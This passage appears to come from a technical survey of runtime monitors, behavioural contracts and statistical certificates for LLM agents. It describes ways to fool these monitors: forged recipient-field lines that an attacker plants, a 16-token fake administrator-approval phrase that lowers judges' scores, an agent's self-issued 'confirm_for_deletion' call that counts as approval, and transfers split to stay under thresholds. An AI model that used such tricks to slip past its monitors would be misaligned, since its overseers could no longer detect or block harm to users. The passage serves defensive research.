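With only 123 benign runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 22% and 38%. Even 22% would be too high for a gate, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the generic policies only for selecting runs for a person to review. In the banking tasks, the policies flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because moving money is a banking assistant's normal work.

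The AgentDojo figures are for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much older model than those in use now. Across the 22 models with recordings, detection ranged from 48% to 92%. No agent ran with the monitor in place, so the study does not show whether a blocked agent would have found another way to do harm, or how many of the flagged benign tasks would have failed. In every attack it flagged, the monitor raised an alarm at or before the final harmful call, early enough to block it. Some of the early alarms may have been about a legitimate step in the user's task.

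On a third collection, R-Judge, the generic policies flagged 24% of unsafe records and 16% of safe ones. Many of R-Judge's unsafe records involve misinformation or bad advice, which the order of tool calls does not reveal. ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe records, but Xiao and colleagues had written its contracts from R-Judge's list of risks.

### Formulas without approvals or timestamps

The monitor looks for violations, so it evaluates the policy on deletions in this form:

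destroy(o) ∧ ¬◆approve(o)

The symbol ∧ means "and". None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the second half is always true and only destroy(o) remains. The other four policies simplify in the same way, so a list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts.

AgentDojo could not have recorded approvals, because its user writes only one message, at the start. STAC's users write 2.6 messages on average, but only three of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. This lack of approvals is specific to these attack collections. In τ-bench, where the policy requires the agent to ask before changing anything, the user gives permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench does not label attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection on it.

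The approvals that do appear can cause the monitor to miss attacks. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes something. The monitor counted the third call as an approval and raised no alert, although the agent had made that call itself. This was a miss because every STAC chain is an attack. The policy for STAC also no longer required approval for a particular object, so any approval earlier in the same chain was enough.

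An early version of the word list included "ack" as a sign of acknowledgement. Because "ack" also occurs in "Slack", inviting someone to a Slack workspace counted as approval for everything that followed. Kekatos and colleagues found this error and a related one after their first measurements. Correcting both raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

None of the three collections records real times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test timed policies. One policy allows data to be exported only if consent is less than 24 hours old. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. This confirms that the time limits work as intended, but it does not measure how often agents break such rules.

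### Provenance, and how an attacker can fake it

The AgentDojo runs contain some useful history. In a legitimate banking run, the assistant looks up past transactions and pays a supplier whose account number appears in them. In an attack, it makes the same calls, but the account number appears only in the text of an email.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote one policy that flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in a recipient or sender field, and a similar one for email recipients. Their monitor searched the recorded text for these fields, whereas FORGE follows provenance through a graph of events.

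| Policy | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Office work: any sending or sharing | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| Office work: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

Both refined policies removed false alarms, with a modest drop in detection. The benign samples are very small, but the same pattern appears in the combined recordings from all models, where the banking policy removed 75 false alarms in 700 benign runs.

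An attacker can get past a monitor that checks a run's history by writing text that looks like a recipient field. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the recording of each flagged run, naming the attacker's account in the format of a directory entry. The monitor then accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs, and as a known contact in 99% of the 203 flagged office runs. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence had no effect. Because the runs were already recorded, the added line could change the monitor's decision but not the model's behaviour.

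The repaired check trusts a value only if it came in the answer to a lookup the agent made, so it ignores a planted line that answers no lookup, whatever the line's format. With this change, the false entries succeeded in none of the runs, and the policies flagged as many attacks and as many benign runs as before. The naive and repaired checks give identical results on clean recordings, so a developer cannot tell them apart without testing against an attacker.

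The result covers only this kind of forgery. Kekatos and colleagues note that an attacker who can forge a lookup, or who controls the tool that answers it, could still succeed. An email assistant receives strangers' emails in answer to a real lookup, its own request to read the inbox, so the check must also specify which tools' results can be used to verify a payee. Even the bank's records may not be enough if the policy trusts anyone listed as a sender, because an attacker could get listed by sending the user a penny.

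### What an exact verdict depends on

For a given formula and sequence of recorded events, these monitors return an exact, reproducible verdict instead of an estimate of risk. Four monitors flagged the same 347 STAC chains: MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof, an independently written monitor, and Kekatos and colleagues' own program. Their agreement is good evidence that they evaluate the formula correctly, but all four read the same events, so an error in the record would affect them all.

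An approval missing from the history only blocks a permitted deletion, but a false approval lets a forbidden one through. If a revocation is missing, the assistant would keep sending.

VIGIL treats any action missing from the trace as one that did not happen. In one of its three misses, a skill required the agent to check an archive before deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that created the archive and deleted the file at once, and the trace showed only the call to the script. An operator could also record what happens inside scripts, but this would make the trace much more detailed.

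Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event should carry twelve fields, including a timestamp, an approval identifier, the source of the data and whether that source is trusted. The harness already has this information when it makes a call, so recording it would take little extra work. The harness, not the model, has to fill in the fields.

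## Statistical limits on an agent's behaviour

P1 depends on a fallible classifier, so the assistant's owner needs to know how often it errs and what it would take to reduce the errors. Statistics also help when behaviour changes gradually. Suppose the assistant's emails to tradesmen at first give only a date and time, and a month later mention that the house will be empty all afternoon. It is hard to write a rule for when such emails become too chatty. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, calls this kind of change drift and gives the example of a customer-support agent that starts out professional, then becomes more casual, invents product features or volunteers information it should withhold.

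### Contracts with hard and soft constraints

Bhardwaj proposes a contract that tolerates some violations and forbids others. The fullest definitions are those of Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, because the first paper withheld several formulas under a patent claim, since withdrawn. A contract for the payment assistant might contain:

| Part of the contract | Example |
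|---|---|
| Precondition, which must hold at the start | The user has logged in |
| Hard constraint | No payee receives more than the daily cap |
| Soft constraint | Emails give only the details the recipient needs |
| Recovery | Remind the model of the rule and have it rewrite the email |

A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, but a violation of a soft constraint is acceptable if the agent returns to compliance soon enough. Recovery assigns a sequence of corrective actions to a violated soft constraint. The actions Bhardwaj lists include changing the prompt, reducing the agent's autonomy, calling in a person and ending the session. If the contract has no recovery for a violation, the monitor reports that none exists and leaves the problem to a person or the software in charge of the agent.

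At each step *t*, let C_hard(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold and C_soft(t) the share of soft constraints that hold. An agent satisfies the contract with parameters (p, δ, k) over a session of T steps if, given that the preconditions hold, both of these statements are true:

- With probability at least p, C_hard(t) = 1 at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever C_soft(t) falls below 1 − δ, it is back at 1 − δ or higher within k steps and before the session ends.

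Suppose an assistant has ten soft constraints, with δ = 0.1 and k = 3. If it breaks one, C_soft is 0.9 and no recovery is required. If it breaks two at step 8, C_soft is 0.8 and must return to 0.9 by step 11. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that some descriptions of the framework replace this recovery requirement with a requirement that C_soft always stay within δ of 1. That much stricter version would count step 8 as a failure even if the assistant recovered at step 9.

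The real definition allows frequent violations. With k = 3, an assistant that breaks two soft constraints on three steps out of every four still satisfies the contract, because it always recovers in time. A developer who cares about the total amount of bad conduct needs a separate limit on it.

Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. The probability that it complies at all 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the probability that no violation goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. This linear formula is a lower bound. Under the same independence assumption, the exact probability is (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰, so recovery makes the decay much slower but still exponential, not linear as Bhardwaj describes it.

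The two percentages also measure different things. The 95% includes sessions in which the assistant broke a rule and then made amends, but making amends doesn't satisfy a hard constraint. To have a 99% probability of keeping every hard constraint for 100 steps, the assistant would need about a 99.99% probability of complying at each step.

An operator can claim a value of p only after measuring it. Using Hoeffding's inequality, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that 184 sessions are enough to estimate a compliance rate to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, and 18,445 are enough to estimate it to within one point. A sequential test, which checks the evidence after each session, needs about 58 sessions to tell a rate of 95% from one of 85%. These figures don't hold if a team watches a dashboard and stops when the measured rate looks good. For that case, Bhardwaj and colleagues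 offer a certificate that remains valid whenever the team stops.

### Scoring drift

The contract also produces a drift score, which runs from 0 to 1:

D(t) = w_c · D_compliance(t) + w_d · D_distributional(t)

The first term, D_compliance, is the weighted share of constraints that the agent is breaking at that step. The second compares the mix of the agent's recent actions, P, with the mix Q from a reference session in which it behaved well. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

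JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The sums run over the types of action. The divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The default weights are w_c = 0.6 and w_d = 0.4. If the assistant is breaking one of ten equally weighted constraints and the divergence is 0.2, then

D = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14

A divergence of 0.2 is a large change. If transfers made up 5% of actions in the reference session, they would have to reach about half of recent actions to produce it. A rise from 5% to 20% gives a divergence of only about 0.04, which adds 0.016 to the drift score. The account owner would surely want to know about that rise, so either the alarm level has to be low or the developer has to monitor transfers separately.

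Bhardwaj presents the second term as an early warning, since the mix of actions may shift before the agent breaks any constraint. Whether it works as one depends on how the developer categorises actions. The assistant's increasingly chatty emails are all calls to send_email, so they would not change the mix unless the developer counted different kinds of email separately. But if there are too many categories, most will be nearly empty in a short window of recent actions, and the divergence will fluctuate by chance.

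### What the drift theorem assumes

Bhardwaj's Drift Bounds Theorem gives conditions under which drift stays limited. It models drift with a stochastic differential equation, an equation for a quantity that moves partly at random:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Left alone, the agent drifts away from the contract at rate α. Recovery pulls it back at a rate γD, so the pull grows with the drift. The last term adds random noise of strength σ. The theorem requires α, γ and σ to be positive constants, and a starting value with finite variance that is independent of the later noise. Drift then settles into a normal distribution with

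mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ)

and, for any η > 0, the probability that drift exceeds its mean by more than η at a given moment is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). The effect of the starting value fades exponentially, so faster recovery lowers the average drift and also shortens the time needed to reach it.

For example, if α = 0.02, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.03, average drift is 0.1. The probability that drift is above 0.25 at a given moment is at most exp(−0.2 × 0.15²/0.03²) = exp(−5), or about 0.7%. The probability that it passes 0.25 at some point in a long session is higher, and the theorem does not bound it.

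Bhardwaj's main condition is γ > α, which means that recovery must be faster than natural drift. This only keeps the average drift below 1, which is already the maximum drift score. To keep average drift low, an operator needs γ to be many times α.

The mathematics is standard and sound, but whether an agent follows the equation is an empirical question. The agent's drift may come in jumps, for instance when the provider updates the model or a planted email arrives, and an attacker does not act like random noise. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) credits the contracts with treating soft violations as early signs of drift, but notes that nobody has yet proved quantitatively how well their guarantees hold when conditions change after deployment.

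### Tests of the contracts

Bhardwaj tested the contracts on a benchmark of 200 scenarios, using seven models from six vendors over 1,980 sessions. The monitor detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session, while the agents without a contract detected none. That comparison is not very informative, because software cannot detect violations without a list of constraints. It shows that the monitor detects soft violations, but not whether agents with a contract commit fewer of them.

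Drift stayed below 0.27, and the checks added less than 10 milliseconds per action. Recovery always succeeded for the strongest models, but the success rate across all seven ranged from 17% to 100%. This variation is expected because the usual remedy is to ask the same model to do better. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%, so some agents broke rules that the contract treats as inviolable. A gate that decides whether to allow each call before it runs would have prevented this for constraints that software can check exactly, such as the payment cap.

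### Predicting a violation from past runs

ProbGuard, first released in 2025 as Pro2Guard, is designed to intervene before a violation happens. It uses recorded runs to estimate how likely the agent is to move from one state to another, and represents these estimates as a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. It then calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if that probability is above a threshold.

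Suppose recorded runs of the email assistant give these figures:

| Current state | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Medical file open | 20% start a draft to an outsider, 80% finish safely |
| Draft to an outsider | 30% send private data, 20% return to the file, 50% finish safely |

Let *f* be the probability of an eventual leak when the file is open, and *d* the probability when the draft is open. Then

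f = 0.2d and d = 0.3 + 0.2f

which gives d = 0.3125 and f = 0.0625. With a threshold of 10%, the monitor steps in when the assistant starts the draft. With a threshold of 5%, it steps in as soon as the assistant opens the file, although 15 out of 16 such runs would have ended without a leak. The lower threshold gives more warning and interrupts far more harmless work. A gate that blocks on such forecasts cannot be transparent, since it stops runs that would have complied.

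The probabilities in the table are estimates. If the assistant had reached the draft state 30 times and leaked data nine times, the true leak rate could plausibly be between 15% and 49%. Ray lists ProbGuard among the systems with PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds. Such a bound limits, with high probability, how far an estimate learned from a finite sample can be from the true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the leak rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 independent visits to the draft state.

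Such a bound assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones, and it takes the choice of states as given. The chain above has a single state for a draft to an outsider, whether the user requested the draft or a planted email prompted it. More data will make the average over these two cases more precise, but it won't separate them.

Bhardwaj contrasts ProbGuard, which learns its model from observed runs, with contracts, which a developer specifies before deployment. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, because the drift score also needs a reference mix of actions from an earlier session. If the assistant already behaved badly in that session, that behaviour will count as normal.

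### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

The gate for P1 relies on a judge, a classifier that scores each email on how likely it is to contain personal data. A stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more false blocks. Ray proves that the best achievable trade-off depends only on the information available to the gate, so no software using the same information can improve on it.

Suppose the judge gives only three scores, and tests on emails to unapproved recipients show how often each occurs.

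| Score | Emails with personal data | Emails without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Medium | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Low | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |

A gate that sees only the score cannot distinguish two emails with the same score. All it can do is choose what fraction of each row to block. The cheapest way to reduce misses is to start with the row where blocking catches the most violations for each harmless email it stops, which is the row with the highest ratio. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, and it produces the following choices:

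| Gate blocks | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 5% |
| High and medium | 10% | 30% |
| High, medium and half of low, at random | 5% | 65% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% |

Cutting misses from 10% to 5% more than doubles the false blocks. Adding a second program that reinterprets the scores, or a vote among several such programs, cannot achieve 5% misses with fewer than 65% false blocks, because these programs still cannot distinguish one low-scoring email from another.

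New information, such as a record of which file the text came from, can improve the trade-off, but only if the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs with the same action and instruction, differing only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1% for a judge with 3 billion parameters and 50%, the same as chance, for one with half a billion.

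Misses also accumulate over a run. If a judge misses 5% of violations and one proposed action in a hundred is a violation, the judge has about a 1% chance of letting at least one through in a run of 20 independent actions. If an attacker makes every action a violation, the chance rises to 64%. All these figures assume that a block doesn't affect what the agent proposes next, but real agents often react to a block.

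### A certificate that may block everything

The percentages in the tables above would come from a test sample, and the true rates may be worse. Conformal calibration is a method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee that holds for a finite sample, whatever the distribution of scores. For P1, the developer collects *n* emails that break the policy and has the judge score them. For each possible threshold, she counts the number *m* that would get through. She then picks the least strict threshold for which

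(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target miss rate

The 1 added to the numerator counts the next, unseen violation as a miss. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that a violation in deployment is statistically just like those in the sample. It also holds only on average over samples and runs, so a particular user may not get the target rate.

To limit the risk for a whole run of H actions to δ, Ray sets the target for each action at δ/H. With δ = 5% and 20 actions, the target is 0.25%. Even if a threshold misses none of the n labelled violations in the sample, the bound on its risk is 1/(n + 1), so the developer needs at least 399 violations. With fewer, the only threshold that meets the target blocks every email to an unapproved recipient, which makes the certificate valid but useless. Ray notes that calibrating on whole runs avoids dividing by H, provided the developer has enough runs that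 resemble those in deployment.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 35 were attackers' goals, and used half the data for calibration. At a target of 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything. The sample was too small for any judge to meet the target, because half of 35 is at most 18, and 1/(18 + 1) is 5.3%.

Looser targets can be tested meaningfully. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations on the held-out data but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. With a target of 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that it met the target. The judges saw only the instructions, not the surrounding run, and the paired test shows that context can help a capable judge a great deal. The 78% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many legitimate instructions a well-informed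 judge would block.

### Why the certificate fails under attack

Calibration on ordinary violations protects only against similar violations. When the assistant leaks personal data by accident, nobody has worded the email to get past the judge. An attacker who knows the judge, however, can add text that lowers the score without changing the action or its harm. The certificate assumes that violations in deployment resemble those in the sample, and this assumption fails under such an attack.

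Ray added a single 16-token phrase to the text that the judges saw, claiming prior approval from an administrator. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges in this test. For the other three, the data were consistent with the phrase having no effect.

Ray also shows that if an attacker with a given budget, such as 16 extra tokens, can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the risk for a run of H actions is at most δ + Hη. The developer can restore the original guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target of δ/H − η, but only if η is smaller than δ/H. In the example of 20 actions, δ/H was 0.25%, and an increase of 20 percentage points is 80 times as large. Ray cautions that a measurement at one threshold is not enough to tell whether stricter calibration could work.

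The harder requirement is knowing η. It is the effect of the worst attack within the budget, so testing known attacks gives only a lower bound. Adding attacked emails to the calibration sample has the same weakness, because the next attacker may use a different phrase.

### Whether limits may relax automatically

A monitor that raises too many false alarms needs looser limits, but Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* that attackers can exploit software that loosens them automatically. They measure safety as the gap between an agent's drift and its limit, divided by the limit. With a drift of 0.06 and a limit of 0.085, this margin is 29%. If an attacker can provoke violations until the system raises the limit to 0.12, the margin rises to 50% and the agent looks safer, although its behaviour has not changed.

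Their own design, RiskGate, lets automatic interventions tighten limits but never loosen them. They argue that a person can review and release a wrongly blocked payment, while money that has gone to a fraudster is usually lost. They consider the recovery mechanism in Bhardwaj's contracts incompatible with this principle, and would accept it only if a failed contract stopped the agent, recorded the event and notified a person.

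Marín and Chaudhary's objection is sound against automatic relaxation, but it fits the contracts poorly. They take recovery to mean raising a threshold after a violation, whereas Bhardwaj had defined it as a sequence of corrective actions, and none of the kinds he lists raises a limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep that definition in the sequel, which appeared after the objection. However, the definition would not prevent a developer from writing a recovery action that loosens a limit. Even without any relaxation, the recovery window gives an attacker some room, since an agent may break soft constraints repeatedly as long as it keeps recovering.

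The objection applies more directly to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Among the capabilities its approach to drift still needs, it lists a way to infer relaxed assumptions automatically from observed violations. With such a method, an attacker who can cause violations would supply the evidence for relaxing the assumptions.

When limits only tighten, each false alarm can make the assistant more restrictive until a person intervenes, so an attacker could trigger alarms to make it useless. Some wrong blocks also cannot be reversed, such as one that delays a mortgage payment past its deadline. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their system cannot correct itself when it is too strict.

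They do allow one automatic route to looser limits, a learning algorithm that adjusts thresholds slowly as evidence comes in. It receives these rewards:

| | Block | Allow |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Permitted action | −2.0 | +0.5 |

In both rows, the reward for the right decision is 2.5 higher than for the wrong one, so the algorithm gains from blocking only when a violation is more likely than not. That is lenient for an assistant that moves money, although Marín and Chaudhary describe the rewards as cautious. The algorithm also learns from later investigations, so an undiscovered fraud may count as a correctly allowed payment. A patient attacker could perhaps loosen the limits this way. Marín and Chaudhary have so far argued for RiskGate without measuring how it performs.

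### Harm within normal-looking conduct

Marín and Chaudhary work through an attack that their drift measure does not detect. An attacker attempts five transfers of 4,800 dollars to the same destination within half an hour, each just below the 5,000-dollar threshold for a second person's approval. After four transfers, the divergence is 0.00184, against a limit of 0.085. A separate rule about sequences of transfers blocks the fifth, but the attacker has already moved 19,200 dollars. The figures come from a calculation with assumed inputs, but the reason for the miss is general. The monitor counts types of action without recording destinations or amounts, and a few extra transfers hardly change the proportions.

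A single act is even harder to detect. Suppose ten of the assistant's last 200 actions were transfers, and its next action transfers the user's savings to a stranger. The share of transfers rises from 5% to 5.5%, a divergence of about 0.0001. If the contract has a hard constraint on payees, the monitor will report the breach, but only a gate that checks the payee before the transfer can prevent the loss.

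## How the guarantees of several layers combine

The transfer of the user's savings barely registered on a monitor that counts types of action, but a simple rule about payees would have stopped it. People who run several layers together hope that the layers will cover each other's gaps in this way. The table below shows whether they do in five cases. "Caught" means that the system prevents the harm or, for the slow rise in unusual emails, that the owner learns of it early.

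The proof shows before deployment that the rules satisfy the policy, but it doesn't enforce them. The rules evaluate one proposed call at a time. The monitor reads the record and raises alarms, but it cannot block calls by itself. When all three are combined, a gate applies the proved rules and consults the monitor before each call.

| Case | Proof alone | Rules alone | Monitor alone | All three |
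|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly marked personal data goes to an unapproved recipient | Only if a gate applies the proved rule | Caught | Only if someone reacts before the email leaves | Caught |
| Several transfers together exceed the daily cap | Only if a gate applies the proved rule | Missed | Only if someone reacts before the last transfer | Caught |
| The assistant sends a message after revocation | Only if a gate applies the proved rule | Missed | Only if someone reacts before the message leaves | Caught |
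| Rewording gets personal data past a filter | Missed | Missed | Only if the record shows where the text came from and someone reacts in time | Only if the record shows where the text came from |
| Permitted but unusual emails slowly increase | Missed | Missed | Only if the monitor counts such emails separately | Only if the monitor counts such emails separately |

No single layer reliably stops the split transfers, but the three can do so together. The proof establishes that the rule adds the proposed transfer to the day's total, the monitor keeps that total, and the gate refuses any call that would push it over the cap. In assume-guarantee terms, the monitor guarantees that the total is correct, and the gate guarantees the cap on that assumption.

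The last two cases improve much less. Proofs and rules both rely on the filter's answer, so neither helps when the filter is wrong. If the monitor's record shows that the assistant opened a medical file before writing the email, the gate can block the email regardless of its wording, but this also blocks harmless emails.

### When every layer must hold

If layers check different properties, the run is safe only if all the properties hold. Suppose the assistant keeps within the payment cap in 99% of runs. Of those runs, 98% also respect revocation, and of the runs that do both, 97% leak no personal data. The share of runs that satisfy all three policies is

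0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.941

This is the chain rule of probability, which doesn't assume independence because the second and third figures apply only to runs that passed the earlier checks.

A developer who tests each policy separately gets a different kind of figure. If 99%, 98% and 97% are shares of all runs, the failure rates are 1%, 2% and 3%. In the worst case no two failures fall in the same run, so 6% of runs fail and the guaranteed minimum is

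0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 − 2 = 0.94

In the best case the failures overlap completely, and 97% of runs are safe. The range is narrow only because failures are rare. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that with four components at 75% each, the guaranteed minimum is zero. The figure would be 32% if failures were independent and 75% if they overlapped completely.

### When two layers look for the same violation

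Suppose one filter misses 10% of the emails that leak personal data, and a second filter misses 20%. If the gate blocks every email that either filter flags, a leak gets through only when both miss it. That happens in 10% × 20% = 2% of cases if their mistakes are independent. But if the second filter misses everything the first one misses, 10% of leaks still get through, and the second filter adds no protection.

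Adding a second filter can also add false blocks. If either filter can block an email, and they wrongly block 3% and 5% of permitted emails, together they wrongly block between 5% and 8%. The owner could instead block only the emails that both filters flag. This would block fewer permitted emails, but a forbidden email would get through if either filter missed it.

| The gate blocks when | Misses | Misses if independent | False blocks | False blocks if independent |
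|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter objects | 0% to 10% | 2% | 5% to 8% | 7.85% |
| Both filters object | 20% to 30% | 28% | 0% to 3% | 0.15% |

If failures overlap, a developer who assumes they are independent will be too pessimistic when all the properties must hold, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. The same assumption is too optimistic when one filter is supposed to catch what another misses, because a second filter that misses the same cases adds no benefit.

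### Whether safety needs three stages

Saddek Bensalem and eight co-authors think that a single layer can never be enough, however well engineers build it. They make the case in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper from May 2026. Their example is a robot in a care home. A carer asks it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and disturb nobody during rest periods. Three layers check the robot at different times:

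- The **user layer** checks the plan against the carer's request and the home's policies before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan to enter a room during a rest period.
- The **operational layer** uses sensor data to check whether the robot may act in the present situation. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot skips it. The corridor is dim, so the robot must go slowly.
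- The **functional layer** checks the robot's movements as they happen. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Bensalem and his co-authors divide the work into layers by when information arrives, so the layers don't correspond to proofs, rules and monitors. Those are methods, and any of them could contribute at any layer. For the payment assistant, the user layer covers whether the user asked for the plumber to be paid, and the operational layer covers whether she has since revoked access.

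Bensalem and colleagues compare runs that a check cannot distinguish. Two runs can have the same plan, one with room 15 open and one with it closed. A check that examines only the plan must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Likewise, two runs can start in identical surroundings but only one end in a collision. They conclude that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages either leaves something unchecked or still contains all three stages inside one component.

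No check can use a fact that doesn't exist yet, but it is less clear that this makes three layers necessary. Under the argument for three layers, a single component that checks at three different times counts as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, so no single-component design could be a counterexample. There is still a good reason to prefer visible boundaries, because they let an auditor test each stage separately.

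They also require the check on intent to use only information from before any observation of the world, which by definition rules out merging the first two stages. But a payment gate can check the user's request and the day's total together, just before any money moves. If searching the inbox needs its own permission, the gate can check that before the search. An email assistant also has no continuous movement to control. For such an assistant, the argument supports checking every call against fresh facts, but it doesn't show that three layers are necessary.

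Bensalem and colleagues suppose that the three layers hold in 95%, 90% and 92% of runs, which gives a guaranteed minimum of 77%. Strengthening one layer can compensate for a small weakness in another. If the operational layer drops to 88%, raising the user layer to 99% lifts the minimum to 79%, above the original 77%. Bensalem and colleagues say that such compensation is impossible, but their example uses a larger drop. The operational layer falls to 75%, and raising the other two to 99% brings the minimum back only to 73%.

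The paper answers several alternative views:

- **Training could make agents safe without separate layers.** Bensalem and colleagues regard training as a complement. They doubt that it can replace contracts, because a certifier needs specific claims to test.
- **Guarantees should be yes-or-no.** They prefer such guarantees where possible, but consider probabilities unavoidable for a whole system with a randomly sampled model and noisy sensors.
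- **Three checks in sequence may be too slow.** They limit the proposal to agents whose planning takes longer than the checks.
- **A system could be certified as safe because it blocks everything.** They concede this, and say that no theory of the trade-off with usefulness yet exists for such contracts.

### Measuring how often parts fail together

The original Agent Behavioral Contracts multiplied the reliabilities of several agents, which assumes that the agents fail independently. In the August 2026 sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that assumption on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code scored both agents.

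In 6,000 of the tasks, both agents ran the same model, Mistral Small. One agent failed on 39.4% of these tasks and the other on 37.2%. If the failures were independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. In 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did. This share fell to 74% when the second agent ran another model from the same company, and to 79% when it ran a model from a different company. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that changing the model reliably weakened the association between failures, but that also switching companies made no consistent difference.

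A bad handoff could explain some of the overlap, but the same pattern appeared in two smaller tests where the agents worked separately. Some tasks were probably also harder for every model. The models were small, so the exact figures may not apply to current leading models, and the agents were doing tasks rather than enforcing policies. Still, an owner who has a second copy of the assistant's model review its emails should not expect the two copies to make independent mistakes.

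### Certifying a combination without assuming independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid the assumption by considering every pattern of overlap that fits the measurements. Three layers that each either hold or fail have eight possible combined outcomes. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the lowest probability that all three layers hold under any assignment of probabilities to these outcomes that matches the measured rates.

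The care-home figures are simple enough to do by hand. The layers fail in 5%, 10% and 8% of runs, and Bensalem and colleagues suppose that each pair fails together in 2%. Let *t* be the share of runs in which all three fail. Then at least one layer fails in

5% + 10% + 8% − (2% + 2% + 2%) + t = 17% + t

of runs. Since *t* cannot be more than the 2% for any pair, it lies between 0% and 2%. All three layers therefore hold in 81% to 83% of runs. Knowing the pairwise overlaps has raised the guaranteed minimum from 77% to 81%.

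Bensalem and colleagues give 83% as a guaranteed minimum, but their formula leaves out *t*, so 83% is the maximum. Their exact calculation, with *t* at 0.4%, gives 82.6%. They also use the chain rule to get 85.7%, but their conditional probabilities are inconsistent with the 2% overlaps.

Measured rates have sampling error, so Bhardwaj and colleagues replace each rate with a confidence interval and take the worst case within all the intervals. They tried this on four agents that worked on the same 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of them.

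| Rates supplied to the program | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|
| Each agent and each pair | 24.6% |
| Each agent, each pair and each group of three | 41.2% |

Because these four agents ran on the same tasks, a developer could count how often all four succeeded. An ordinary 95% lower limit on that rate is about 50%, which is better than either figure in the table. The linear program is useful when only parts of a system have run together.

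A standard statistical model of the overlap can overestimate the chance that all components succeed even when it matches every individual and pairwise rate, as in a case that Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed. The model's lower limit was below the true value, as it should be, in only 36% of trials with 250 tasks. With 2,000 tasks, this fell to 1%, because the extra data narrowed the margin of error around the wrong estimate. The limit from the linear program was correct in every trial.

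The certificate still assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution. It doesn't apply to a new model, a different mix of tasks or a rearranged system. Therefore, like a conformal certificate, it doesn't cover attacks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' other certificate is for teams that look at the results after every task, and it doesn't even assume that the tasks are independent. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the whole system's chance of success never exceeds 80%. The stake starts at 1. With one of the bets they tested, each success multiplies the stake by 1.125, each failure halves it, and the certificate is issued when the stake reaches 20. That takes 26 successes if there are no failures, and each failure cancels about six successes. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Overlap between the parts doesn't matter,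 because the bets depend only on whether the whole system succeeded.

This certificate is permanent once issued, because it only establishes that the chance of success was above 80% at some point. In a test of the software, it remained in place through 340 consecutive failures. An owner who wants to know whether the assistant is still reliable needs a separate alarm.

### Merging verdicts that conflict

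When layers disagree about a call, the gate needs a rule for reaching one decision. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, propose one for agents that help military staff plan medical evacuations and supply convoys. Separate monitors check where things may go, the order and timing of events, and what texts say. Each returns one of four verdicts, from mildest to most severe:

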